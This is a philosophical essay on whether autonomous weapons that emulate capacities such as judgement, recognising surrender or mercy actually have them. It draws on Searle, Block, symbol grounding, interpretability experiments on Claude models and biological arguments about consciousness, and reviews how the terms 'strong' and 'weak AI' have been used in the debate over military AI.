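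A jeweller can tell glass from diamond because chemists know what a diamond is. Similarly, to tell whether a weapon has a capacity or only emulates it, we need to know what it is to have that capacity, and that varies from one capacity to another.

### Three kinds of capacity

*Result capacities*, such as adding, winning at chess and detecting missiles, are abilities to bring about a certain outcome. A radar system detects missiles if it reliably gives a warning when a missile is coming and stays silent when none is. No discovery about its internal workings could show that it only seems to detect them. Emulating a capacity means producing its outward results, so a machine that completely emulates a result capacity has that capacity, and premise 4 is false.

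The emulation has to be complete. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block describes a man called Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones seems to play brilliantly, and unless the games end in draws he will beat one of them. But he would be stuck if either grandmaster went home, so he can get the right result only in special conditions. Speed can also be part of the result, since a missile warning is useful only if it comes before the missile lands.

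*Process capacities*, such as reasoning and judging, depend partly on how the result comes about. A magistrate who decides every case by tossing a coin hasn't judged any of them, even if all her verdicts happen to be correct.

To have an *inner-state capacity*, such as feeling fear or caring about someone, is to be in a certain mental state. An actor can tremble without being afraid, and a frightened soldier can look calm. Block recalls the philosopher Hilary Putnam's example of people who feel pain but have no tendency to show it. We can also imagine people who pretend perfectly to be in pain but feel none.

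One objection to this sorting is that adding belongs with reasoning. Haugeland held that manipulating symbols without attending to their meanings is not reasoning, because what is reasonable depends on what the symbols mean. A pocket calculator doesn't attend to the meaning of "7", so perhaps it doesn't really add. The computer scientist John McCarthy discussed this example in his *Review of John Haugland's Artificial Intelligence* (1987) and thought the demand for attention to meaning leads to an infinite regress. If we could apply a rule only by attending to what it means, we would need another rule for doing that, and so on, so at some point the machinery must simply carry out the logic.

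The word "add" also has more than one sense. A shopkeeper who asks whether a till can add wants to know whether its totals are correct, but a teacher who asks whether a child can add may want to know whether the child understands numbers. Only the shopkeeper is asking about a result capacity. The sorting therefore applies to senses of words, and anyone who says a weapon lacks a capacity needs to say which sense they mean.

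Searle would object to separating reasoning from feeling, since he thought a program could imitate either one and produce neither. But reasoning is harder to fake than feeling. A man can pretend to grieve without grieving, but if he pretends to reason well by giving good arguments on any subject raised, it seems he must work them out, which is reasoning. Block noticed this difference but still described a machine that could fake intelligence.

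### Block's lookup-table machine

Block's machine can pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. If the test lasts an hour, the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite, because people can type only so much in that time. Block imagines programmers listing every conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what his Aunt Bertha would say.

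When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations on its list that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints the second line. When the judge responds, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, picks one and prints the fourth. It repeats this until the hour is up.

The machine has a sensible reply to anything the judge might type, but according to Block it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block thought a machine's intelligence would be its own if its makers gave it general methods for learning and solving problems. He also counted Martians as intelligent even if their minds were very different from ours. He concluded only that some ways of producing sensible behaviour are too simple to be intelligent.

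Block argued that the same method could work for a robot, because its senses could also have a finite number of possible inputs. A camera that records 100 by 100 dots, each black or white, can produce about 10<sup>3010</sup> different images, so the number of possible films of limited length is also finite. In principle, a team could list every film a combat robot's camera might record and write "fire" or "hold" next to each one. The robot could then spare all the right people without judging anything. The team would have judged every case in advance, but Block noted that such a machine would be just as unintelligent if it had arisen by cosmic accident, in which case nobody would have judged anything.

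Nobody could build such a machine. Block gives a rough estimate of 10<sup>1500</sup> possible strings for an hour's conversation, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that the machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*. That is fair, but it makes the machine less useful as evidence about real weapons, because a weapon that coped well with a huge range of situations could not be using a complete list. Block also suggested that a much smaller list and a bag of tricks might match ordinary people, who misread questions and get bored, so a good record in a short trial would be weaker evidence than success across a huge range of situations.

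### Replies to Block

Behaviourists about intelligence hold that it consists in behaviour or the capacity for it. Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that Block's machine is not intelligent, but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows this. He compares the machine to a man who woos someone by reciting poetry that another man whispers to him. Reciting is a different activity from speaking for oneself, but the judge cannot tell from the conversation that the machine is reciting. She would have to learn where its words came from, which is close to what Block meant by the process behind them.

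Dennett proposed that an intelligent system must give sensible replies without a search that grows exponentially with the length of the task. The lookup-table machine fails this condition. Block replied that the condition is about what happens inside the system, so adopting it means giving up behaviourism. He also pointed out that human thought may only postpone an exponential search long enough to be useful, in which case humans would fail a strict version of the condition too.

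Functionalists think that mental states are defined by their causal roles, including their effects on one another, so they can agree with Block about the lookup table. Looking up an entry involves nothing like the interactions in a brain. Chalmers bases his case for machine minds on causal organisation rather than behaviour, and allows that a giant lookup table might produce any given behaviour without having a mind.

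Functionalists may find another of Block's examples harder to accept. He imagined a computer that calculates the paths of all the particles in your body and uses the results to control a robot. When you do philosophy, the robot produces the same arguments, but Block thought the machine would be calculating particle paths, not doing philosophy. Chalmers's view implies that if the simulation shared your brain's causal organisation, it would share your thoughts, except any that depend on your surroundings. Block admitted that he had not fully argued for his view.

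Premise 4 is therefore contested for process capacities. Block's machine is a good reason to think that something *could* emulate judgement without judging, but it does not show that everything that emulates judgement fails to judge. If a machine picked out the relevant features of a situation, weighed them against each other and changed its answer when they changed, it might be emulating judgement by judging, though we would need to know how it worked to tell.

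The premise that emulating a capacity is not enough for having it is strongest for capacities that involve inner states, such as fear. Even functionalists who think fear is just a causal role can accept it, because that role includes causes and effects inside the system, which outward behaviour does not guarantee. Only a behaviourist about fear has to reject the premise, and Putnam's examples make that position hard to hold. The premise implies that acting afraid is not enough for feeling fear, but it leaves open whether machines can feel it.

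### Sorting military capacities

The table gives what seems the most natural place for five capacities that matter in war.

| Capacity | Kind | Possible dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying a tank | Result | Very little |
| Recognising surrender | Result or process | Whether it requires understanding the gesture |
| Weighing civilian harm | Mostly process | Whether weighing is more than calculating |
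| Showing mercy | Inner state | Whether acting for the right reason is enough |
| Respecting an enemy | Inner state | Whether treating him correctly is enough |

If a sensor can pick out tanks in heavy rain, under netting and among wooden decoys, it can identify tanks. Someone who distrusts it should look for conditions in which it makes mistakes.

Recognising surrender is harder to classify. It involves detecting another person's state of mind, which does not require being in that state. If recognising surrender just means telling people who are giving up from people who are not, a machine that does this reliably has the capacity. But it might mean understanding the gesture as a message from one person to another. That would make it at least a process capacity, and Searle would say that it requires intentionality.

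Part of this dispute may be about words. Russell and Norvig observe that English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim, while the Russian equivalent of "swim" applies to ships. This difference in usage doesn't matter to naval engineering. Similarly, if two people agree about what a weapon does and how it works, and disagree only about whether to call this "recognising" surrender, the surrendering soldier has no reason to care which of them is right. A fuller kind of recognition would matter to him if it made mistakes less likely, or if he had a right to it.

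Part of weighing civilian harm is a result capacity. A machine can estimate how many civilians a strike will kill, and people can compare its estimates with the actual deaths over many strikes. Deciding whether that number is excessive relative to the value of destroying a bridge is different, because no later count can show that the decision was right. We have to look at the reasons for it. It is also unclear what a perfect emulation of this judgement would be, since experienced commanders may disagree, and a machine that matched one of them would differ from another.

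A soldier who tries to shoot a prisoner has not shown mercy if his gun jams and the prisoner lives. A machine that holds its fire when someone is helpless is at least responding to that person, but we usually think mercy involves some concern for the person spared, which would make mercy an inner-state capacity. But a governor might commute a death sentence after careful thought while feeling nothing for the prisoner, and this still looks like mercy. If it is, mercy may depend on reasons rather than feelings, which would make it more like a process capacity.

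Armies can respect a ceasefire by not shooting, whatever they think of the other side, and an autonomous weapon could do that too. Respecting an enemy as a person seems to require more, such as believing that his life matters. A machine could treat him perfectly without believing that, so premise 4 is strong here. But premise 1, that the decision requires the capacity, is then harder to defend, because some soldiers despise the people they are fighting and still follow the rules. A critic who thinks a decision to kill requires this kind of respect must either object to those soldiers making it or explain why they are different from the machine.

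## Whether the argument applies to systems that learn from data

Searle took his example from Schank's programs, which used rules and facts about restaurants that people had written by hand. Modern language models, and most software that recognises objects in camera images, instead get their behaviour from training on data. Some researchers think this makes genuine understanding possible.

### Weights instead of rules

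Most of these systems are *neural networks*, programs that turn one list of numbers into another through many multiplications and additions. In a network that classifies photographs, the first list might give the brightness of each pixel. Each unit in the network multiplies the numbers it receives by numbers of its own, called *weights*. It adds up the results and passes the total to the next layer of units, often after replacing a negative total with zero. The last layer produces a score for each possible label, such as "surrendering" or "attacking".

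The weights start out random, so the first scores are useless. Engineers run the network on photographs that people have labelled. After each batch, the training program works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have brought the scores closer to the right labels, and adjusts the weights accordingly. If training goes well, the network can classify photographs that were not in the training data. A language model learns in much the same way, but its first task is to predict the next fragment of a text.

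An engineer can find the part of Schank's program that deals with restaurants, but a trained network has no line of code about raised arms, and often nobody knows what a particular weight does. This difference matters to some of the arguments discussed earlier. The puns of Block's lookup-table machine came from its programmers, but no programmer thought of the puns that a language model makes, although the model may have copied some of them from its training text. Training is also a kind of learning, so a trained network might pass Dretske's test for having states with genuine content.

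Searle would say that training makes no difference to his argument, because the man in the room could use a book of weights instead of a rulebook. He would look up the numbers for the Chinese characters in a question, do the arithmetic with pencil and paper, and look up the character that matches the result. A model with 100 billion weights would require roughly 100 billion multiplications for each character, which would take him about 3,000 years at one a second, and he still wouldn't know what the question was. He could also do the training by hand, since that is arithmetic too. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) likewise applies Searle's criticism to neural networks as well as to programs that manipulate symbols. The usual replies to the Chinese room also apply, since the man with the weights is still only one part of a system.

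Learning from data has made AI much broader, however. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026) described how its Claude models could notice a bug in computer code, identify a protein's function from its raw sequence, and plan the rhymes in a couplet. The company also reported that Claude Opus 4.7, working without human help, was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at robotics tasks that people had completed less than a year before. The leading models of late 2026 are not narrow AI, so if an army builds a weapon around one, critics cannot call it "weak AI" in the popular sense. But this breadth does not settle whether Searle's claim is true, since he could just as easily have let the man in the room give perfect answers about everything.

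### Words defined by other words

Other arguments do depend on how a system learns. In 1990 Harnad extended Searle's argument into the *symbol grounding problem*, the problem of how symbols could mean something to the system that uses them and not only to the people who interpret them. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) compares symbols that lack such meaning to the words in a book, which mean nothing to the book.

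Harnad's example was a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. If you know no Chinese, looking up a word only leads you to more Chinese words, however many you look up. Someone who already speaks another language might eventually work out the meanings, as scholars have done with ancient scripts, but someone trying to learn a first language this way would have nothing to connect the characters to.

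Harnad's solution was to connect a basic set of symbols to the senses. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), the system would first form representations that resemble what its senses receive, then reduce them to the features that matter for sorting things into categories. These categories would give the basic symbols their meaning, and the system could build other symbols by combining the basic ones. For example, a system that could already recognise tanks and wood might learn what a decoy is from the description "a wooden tank". Harnad hoped that neural networks would handle the sensory part and a symbolic program would combine the symbols.

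A language model trained only on text seems to be in the same position as the person with the dictionary, though it has far more text to work from. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, made this argument with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding patterns, and in time it can predict one speaker's replies to the other. Then it cuts the cable and starts sending the replies itself.

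The octopus handles small talk well. When the islander describes a new coconut catapult, the octopus can reply convincingly with vague praise. Then a bear attacks the islander, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus does not know what bears or sticks are, so it cannot give a useful answer.

Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on linguistic form (the words and their arrangement) cannot learn meaning. They defined meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what the speaker intends to communicate.

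The story makes one claim about how well a system performs and another about whether it has the capacity it imitates. The bear is meant to show that the octopus will fail in an unfamiliar emergency. Today's language models give sensible answers to questions like the islander's, so the story is a poor guide to their performance. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the models were trained on a great deal of text about bears and the octopus had only two people's messages. Still, text contains much more usable information about the world than the story suggests.

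The claim about possession is that the octopus would not know what its words meant even if it gave good advice, so good advice cannot refute the claim. A critic could reply that we often learn about hidden things from their effects, as astronomers learn about black holes, and that what people write is an effect of what they intend. Bender and Koller could answer that astronomers already know what mass and motion are, while the octopus starts with only signals. The two sides disagree mainly about whether patterns in the signals could ever be enough to start from.

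### Cameras and consequences

One answer to the octopus argument is that a language model has an indirect causal connection to bears. People saw bears and wrote about them, and their writing shaped the model's weights. On an externalist theory, this connection might be enough for the model's states to be about bears. Similarly, most of us can talk about black holes only because we got the term from other people. A defender of the octopus argument will say that we can borrow words this way only because we already understand many others through our own senses.

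Adding cameras gives a system a more direct connection to the world. Lerchner (2026) argues in *The Abstraction Fallacy* that no program can produce consciousness, but agrees that a robot with sensors and the ability to act solves the part of the grounding problem that concerns reference, since its symbols can be connected to things outside it. This concession matters for the argument about weapons because an autonomous weapon has sensors and acts on what they detect.

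However, a state that is grounded in the world through a camera may still be about the wrong thing. Suppose that all the photographs of surrender in the training data showed men in daylight, and all the photographs of attacks showed men at dusk. The network might learn to respond to the brightness of the sky. Its engineers would read the output as "surrendering", but the state would track daylight, and the weapon might shoot men who surrendered at dusk. The engineers could discover the mistake by testing the network on photographs of men surrendering at dusk.

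A system can also learn from the results of its own actions. In *reinforcement learning*, the training program adjusts the weights to make actions that led to a high score more likely. If a robot in a simulated battle scores higher when it spares people who have surrendered, training may preserve a state that responds to raised arms *because* that response increased the score. This is a bit like natural selection preserving hearts because they pumped blood, and it comes closer to the kind of history that Dretske required. A state can be about raised arms even if nothing in the robot cares what happens to the people surrendering, and even if, as some people will object, the engineers chose the score and the robot has no reason to care about it.

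### Looking inside a language model

Researchers can now examine the numbers inside a network while it runs, and alter them to see how its answers change. This work is called *interpretability*. According to *J-Space* (2026), an earlier Anthropic study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced hidden steps of reasoning and the planning of rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the paper behind Anthropic's July 2026 article, used a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to produce that word, immediately or later in the text. The researchers averaged this effect over a thousand prompts to separate a general readiness to use the word from the effects of any one text. They called the part of the model's activity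 that these patterns make up the *J-space*.

In one experiment, researchers gave Claude the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and Claude completed it with "8". The word "spider" was in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the pattern for it appeared partway through Claude's processing. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered "6".

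They also asked the model for the capital, language, continent and currency of France, and in each case replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China". The answers became Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. If the model had stored a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, this replacement should have changed at most one answer.

Another experiment measured how much these patterns affect the model's answers. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from one of 14 categories, such as a sport, and then name it. They divided the model's representation of each item into the part inside the J-space and the part outside it, then swapped one part for that of a different item to try to make the model name the new item. The part inside typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variation in the representation, but swapping it put the new item among the model's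 five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the part outside at equal strength did so in 5%. Swapping the lens patterns themselves worked in 88%.

These results are good evidence that the model does more than look up stored answers. Block's machine has no shared representation of France that someone could replace, and no intermediate step at which it identifies a spider. If reasoning is a process capacity, experiments like these are the kind of evidence we need. Anthropic invited neuroscientists and philosophers to comment. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also commented, and he replicated some of the findings on a model whose weights are public.

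The experiments also show why fluent answers are poor evidence of reasoning. When the researchers removed the most active contents of the J-space throughout a text, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its success at reasoning in several steps fell almost to zero. In another test, they gave it a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model said the passage was in French and, when asked for an author who wrote in the language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish. The model relied on different internal states to answer questions about the language and to write in it. If a weapon worked in a similar way, its explanation of why it fired might not draw on the state that led it to fire.

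These experiments don't refute Searle's argument. Suppose someone replaces the numbers for "spider" in the room with the numbers for "ant". The man will hand back "6" instead of "8", and he still won't know that the question was about legs. The experiments show how the numbers affect the answer, which Searle never disputed. They don't show by themselves that the numbers are about spiders, because the pattern for "spider" might be connected only to patterns for other words, like an entry in Harnad's dictionary. Some patterns have other connections, since the lens also picked up the model recognizing a face in a photograph.

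### Thoughts that a system can report

The researchers borrowed the term "workspace" from *global workspace theory*, a theory of consciousness in neuroscience. According to this theory, many parts of the brain work separately and unconsciously, and a piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to the other parts. Dehaene and Naccache, who both helped develop the theory, compare the J-space with the human workspace in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They describe several close similarities, the limits of the comparison, and further tests researchers could try.

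Philosophers distinguish two senses of "conscious". Information is *access-conscious* if a system can report it, reason with it and use it to guide action. A state is *phenomenally conscious* if there is something it is like to be in it, as with pain. Anthropic thinks its results have "something substantial to say about access consciousness", but says they do not show that Claude can have experiences. Philosophers disagree about whether access consciousness guarantees experience, and the experiments can't settle this because both sides would predict the same results.

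A model's vivid description of its own experience is weak evidence that it has any. When the researchers removed the J-space from Claude, its descriptions of what it was like to be itself became flatter and more mechanical, but so did its descriptions of what somebody else was experiencing in an imaginary scene. The J-space seems to help the model write about experience in general.

*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) accepts that such reports, and similarities between a model and a brain, can make it reasonable to think consciousness more likely. It objects to treating them as proof, partly because it may be unclear what is supposed to be conscious. In a chatbot, the conscious thing might be the network, one run of the program, or the character the network has learned to portray.

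### The biological case against machine minds

Searle thought that brains have causal powers that programs lack, but he did not say which powers produce a mind. The neuroscientist Anil Seth has tried to fill this gap. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he argues for a form of biological naturalism in which only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them.

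Seth argues, in part, that brains have nothing like the division between software and hardware. The same program can run on many computers because engineers design them to make the physical details irrelevant. In a brain, signalling is mixed up with the upkeep of the cells. Seth cites work by Chintaluri and Vogels suggesting that some neurons fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging chemicals. He also cites the philosopher Rosa Cao, who points out that nitric oxide carries signals in the brain by spreading freely through cell membranes, so a silicon neuron would have to detect it in an impractically large number of places.

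These examples are a problem for Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons with chips, which assumes that a chip could do everything a neuron does that matters. If no chip could, the person's behaviour might change during the operation, and there would be no puzzle about experience fading while behaviour stayed the same. A defender of Chalmers can answer that the argument is about what would follow if the replacement were perfect. Seth replies that we learn little about the actual world by imagining things the laws of nature may rule out.

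Seth also gives a reason to connect experience with life. He thinks that the brain constantly predicts the state of the body to keep it alive, and that emotions are closely connected to this regulation, which would explain why they feel good or bad. Living cells also continually rebuild themselves. A computer produces output but does not make itself, just as a car factory makes cars but not itself. On this view, a weapon has no bodily stake in anything, even if its software gives a high priority to avoiding damage.

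Seth does not claim to have disproved the view that computation is enough for consciousness. He also treats intelligence differently from consciousness, because intelligence is mainly about what a system can do, and he thinks a sufficiently accurate simulation of an intelligent process may be intelligent. So someone could accept his whole case about consciousness and still think a machine can recognise surrender.

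Functionalists can accept the biological facts and deny that they are necessary for a mind. An aeroplane's wing produces lift without having to grow, heal or supply cells with blood, as a bird's wing does. Perhaps neurons have to keep themselves alive only because evolution had to build brains out of cells. If nitric oxide matters because of how it changes the brain's processing, a simulation could include those changes. They can also repeat that a simulated calculation is a real one. A comment on *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* gives the example of a simulated Atari console, which still lets you play the game.

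Seth agrees that this is true of computations, but thinks that applying it to consciousness assumes that consciousness is a computation. He is right that the Atari example doesn't show that it is. But his biological examples don't rule it out, since a process can be essential to a brain without being essential to experience. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner raises the further difficulty that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. If so, engineers might be able to build a machine that has them.

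Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, tries to rule out conscious programs without relying on any theory of consciousness. He argues that because the voltages in a chip vary continuously, someone has to decide which count as a 1 and which as a 0 before the chip can be described as computing. He calls whoever does this the *mapmaker*, and says that a mapmaker must already have experiences to have the concepts that the symbols stand for. If computation depends on a conscious mapmaker, it cannot be what produces consciousness.

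Like Searle with his chess moves and share prices, Lerchner argues that one sequence of voltages could be a melody or a stream of market data, depending on how someone interprets it. He thinks this applies to neural networks too, because a computer stores each weight as one of a finite set of numbers. The network therefore still manipulates symbols that people have defined, even though people often describe it as working with continuous quantities.

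Some philosophers, including Gualtiero Piccinini, hold that a device's own organisation determines what it computes, whether or not anyone interprets it. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) defends Lerchner against this view, arguing that we still need a mapmaker to decide which physical systems count as doing the same computation. But people also decide which animals count as mammals, and mammals existed long before people did. Lerchner may be right that a voltage is a 1 only because we treat it as one. It doesn't follow that the causal pattern among the voltages depends on us, and functionalists like Chalmers think that pattern is what matters. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the change affected the next processing steps regardless of what anyone called the two patterns.

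Lerchner also argues that a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, never because something hurts. But a neuron fires because charged particles cross its membrane, and people still feel pain. Lerchner would answer that in a living brain the physical process itself constitutes the pain. If that is possible, we need some reason to think that the physical process in a chip could not constitute an experience too. Lerchner allows that a nonliving machine might be conscious because of what it is made of and how that material behaves, but never because of its program. So even someone who accepted his argument would have to know which physical processes produce experience, and whether a particular weapon's hardware has them, to rule out experience in that weapon.

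## How the distinction has been applied to weapons

Most of the people who brought the terms "strong AI" and "weak AI" into the debate about weapons wanted to know whether a robot could obey the law of war, and they used "strong AI" for the sort of robot that might. Few cared whether a chip can have experiences, though some also took up parts of Searle's question, usually without separating it from their own.

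### Human-level robots and the law of war

The UK Ministry of Defence's *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011) was a discussion paper about drones, meant to start a debate rather than state an agreed position. It criticised the use of "automatic" and "autonomous" as interchangeable terms. It also suggested describing drones to the media as "remotely piloted", because "unmanned" could make people worry about how much control humans had.

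Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) quotes the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a machine with "true artificial intelligence" as one with "a similar or greater capacity to think like a human". The ministry contrasted such machines with "complex and clever automated systems", and thought that autonomous weapons would need some form of AI to comply fully with the law of war.

If thinking like a human means solving the problems that people can solve, true AI is general AI. If it means really thinking, a drone that did everything a pilot does might still be only a clever automated system. The ministry probably meant the ability to solve problems, since the paper was about what drones could do for British defence by 2030, but the word "true" suggests real thinking.

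The ministry's old definition of "autonomous" required an understanding of higher-level intent, so almost every actual weapon counted as "automated". *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control*, by the British campaign group Article 36, reports that the ministry later acknowledged that other states defined the term differently. The group is named after the treaty article that requires states to review new weapons. In *Shifting definitions* (2018), it welcomed signs that the ministry was becoming more flexible, and thought pressure from campaigners and members of parliament was the likely reason.

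The American law professor John McGinnis defined "strong AI" more clearly in *Accelerating AI* (2010), as machines with "the general human capacity for abstract thought and problem solving". This definition describes general AI and leaves open whether the machines have minds. But he then said that strong AI depends on functionalism, which he took to be the view that thinking can occur in a computer as well as in a brain, and he used the systems reply to defend it against the Chinese room argument.

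Given his own definition, McGinnis didn't need to answer Searle, because Searle's argument sets no limit on the problems a machine can solve. The argument is a problem for McGinnis only if "abstract thought" requires a real mind, and his case for military robots doesn't depend on that.

He argued that robots would make war less destructive. Chemical and biological weapons would be less useful against them than against soldiers. An army with none of its own people in danger could use stun guns more often. It would also need less force to protect its troops, so it could be held to a stricter standard of proportionality. He also thought that robots might become better than other weapons at sparing civilians. Most of these advantages would come from keeping soldiers away from the fighting, which remote control also does. His main example of success, the Predator drone, had a human pilot on the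 ground.

McGinnis wanted the United States to fund research into strong AI that would be friendly to people and, separately, to develop military robots. He did not think the country had to wait for the research before developing the robots. Human Rights Watch conflated the two proposals when it described him as an advocate of robotic weapons with strong AI.

*Losing Humanity*, a Human Rights Watch report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, discusses strong AI briefly. It says supporters of these weapons hoped strong AI would make them obey the law, a more ambitious approach than programming them with legal constraints. Human Rights Watch replied that strong AI might never exist. It also expected robotics to develop faster than AI, so armies would deploy autonomous weapons before anyone knew whether strong AI was possible.

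Today's models can do many kinds of tasks, which weakens the first of these replies, at least if strong AI means general AI. The warning about timing still applies, because an army can fit a narrow program to a gun regardless of what the best models can do elsewhere.

Human Rights Watch also argued that even weapons with human-like cognition would lack "emotion, compassion, and the ability to understand humans". A machine might well solve every problem that a person can without feeling anything, so general AI could lack emotion and compassion. But understanding humans includes solving problems that people solve, such as working out what a frightened man is about to do, and a machine that couldn't do this would not have the general capacity that McGinnis described. Human Rights Watch could reply that nobody can understand people without having feelings, but that psychological claim needs its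 own evidence.

Much of its concern about compassion was about how soldiers and robots would behave. It argued that soldiers who identify with civilians are less willing to kill them, and that even hardened troops may turn on a leader who orders them to fire on their own people, while robots would obey. A robot that reliably refused such orders would address this concern even if it felt nothing.

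Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) separates the two claims more clearly. It says a weapon is unlikely ever to interpret people's behaviour as well as a person does, but adds that better technology would not remove its objection based on human dignity. The objection is that machines would kill without being able to understand or respect the value of a life, "because they are not living beings". This reason does not depend on how narrow a system is. It needs support from something like Seth's biological argument, as well as an argument that respect for life depends on being alive.

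Stewart (2015), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a paper for the US Naval War College, called the systems of the time "weak AI". They included Apple's assistant Siri, which could do only a few things, and the computer opponents in war games, which would soon fail if exposed to the real world. Strong AI would match human cognitive capacity. Stewart also gave a "philosophical view", in which weak AI tries to simulate thought and strong AI "could actually engage in real thinking".

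The philosophical view makes no difference to the rest of the paper. Stewart answered the objection that nobody can program emotions or values by saying that AI would not need them to give an army an advantage. Searle could have agreed with this, and with the paper's prediction that people will build "emotionally stunted, sociopathic AIs" with access to defence systems.

Stewart didn't use the general sense consistently either. Stewart advises commanders facing an enemy's strong AI to confront it with messy problems, such as an insurgency involving religion and public opinion, because AI would probably think quickly but in a "linear" way. But a machine that matched human cognitive capacity should cope with an insurgency about as well as human officers do. The AI in this advice is more like a faster version of the war-game opponents that Stewart calls weak.

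### A note about chess and *Jeopardy!*

In a 2015 paper, the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued against autonomous weapons on the grounds that no set of rules can replace moral judgement and that machines cannot act for moral reasons. In a note, they called the weapons they had in mind "weak AI", because their abilities, however sophisticated, were "confined to a narrow domain of decision-making". Such a weapon would not be good at chess, and it couldn't play the quiz game *Jeopardy!*, diagnose an illness from a list of symptoms, or pass the Turing test. They added that its decisions might still be a mystery to the people who made it.

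This is the popular sense of "weak AI". The note describes an imagined weapon, not the limits of AI in 2015. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion in 1997 and its Watson had won at *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but neither machine could play the other's game.

A single general model can now do everything on the list. It can answer quiz questions on almost any subject, suggest a diagnosis from a list of symptoms, and play chess, although specialised programs play much better. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported a Turing test in which judges exchanged messages with a person and a machine for five minutes. When the machine was GPT-4.5 with instructions to play a human-like character, the judges took it for the person 73% of the time. The note's description would not fit a weapon that ran on a model like this.

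Their argument would be only slightly weaker, however. They think that acting for a moral reason requires attitudes that AI cannot have, such as a belief about what counts as a reason. Elsewhere in their notes, they cite Searle and Block against the idea that engineers could one day replicate the human mind. These claims are about whether machines have minds, so a machine's skill at chess has no bearing on them. Their objection about rules would also apply to a system with broad abilities if it made its decisions by following rules.

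The note does make their conclusion easier to accept. Most readers will agree that a missile that cannot hold a conversation has no moral motives, but they may be less sure about a system that can discuss its motives at length. Such a system may also lack moral motives, but showing this requires an argument, which the note doesn't give. Nor is the note evidence that weapons only emulate judgement, since it defines weak AI by its narrowness, not by its lack of a mind.

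### What armed forces use now

Some writers think the AI in weapons will stay narrow because armies want it that way. In *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Dombrovszki (2021) distinguishes general AI from "modular" AI, which excels at one task. He argues that an army wants a machine to carry out its orders, so any ability that does not help with this would be a drawback.

He seems mostly right about the software on the weapons themselves. *Autonomous or "Semi" Autonomous Weapons?* (2015), a post on the international politics blog Duck of Minerva, divided a weapon's work into four functions: moving, navigating, targeting and triggering. A Samsung sentry robot could find targets by their heat and movement, but could not do the other three by itself. The Israeli Harpy could fly to an enemy radar transmitter and attack it, after a person had chosen that type of target. The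 post called the software in weapons like the Harpy "stupid" by the standards of AI, because it only searched its sensor data for something that fitted a description.

Some newer weapons use trained neural networks for these functions. In Ukraine, the pilot of an attack drone may select a vehicle on a video screen, and a small vision model on the drone then tracks it and steers towards it if jamming cuts the radio link. The model cannot consider whether the vehicle is a lawful target. It is weak AI in the popular sense, and hardly anyone would say that it has a mind.

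Armed forces have adopted general models mainly as tools for planners and analysts. In a 2023 demonstration by the software company Palantir, an operator asked a language model about enemy activity, and it generated three options for attacking a tank, using an aircraft, long-range artillery or a ground team carrying missiles. In March 2025 the Pentagon hired Scale AI to build Thunderforge, a system that uses AI agents in military planning and war games. That July the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

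"Weak" is the wrong word for these models if it means narrow. In 2015 Stewart listed advising a commander's planning staff and analysing intelligence among the future jobs of strong AI. The label may be right if it means having no mind, but we cannot tell from the work the models do.

The claim that weapon systems are weak AI is easiest to defend for a drone's tracking software, which makes few of the decisions that seem to require judgement. Someone has usually decided earlier what to attack and whether the expected civilian deaths would be excessive, perhaps relying on a language model's summary. Planning software is not an autonomous weapon as long as an officer has to approve each strike. But Human Rights Watch pointed out in 2012 that a person without enough time to override a computer is effectively out of the loop. The same would be true of an officer who had a few seconds to consider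 each target a model suggested.

An article in Military Strategy Magazine warns that armies may be expecting too much of AI. It cites the AI researcher J. Mark Bishop, who used the Chinese room in 2021 to argue that computers will never understand anything, and therefore will always be prone to absurd mistakes and never transfer what they know smoothly from one domain to another. The article's examples include an image classifier that labelled an apple an iPod because a piece of paper saying "iPod" was stuck to it. In a test of a system for detecting people, US marines approached unnoticed by turning somersaults and hiding under cardboard boxes.

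The failures in the marines example are a serious concern for anyone thinking of buying a robot sentry. But Searle's argument does not predict such failures, so Bishop also has to assume that broad competence requires understanding. Since 2021, language models have become competent across a very wide range of subjects. Bishop's argument therefore fails, because either that competence does not require understanding or the models have some.

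### Who is to blame

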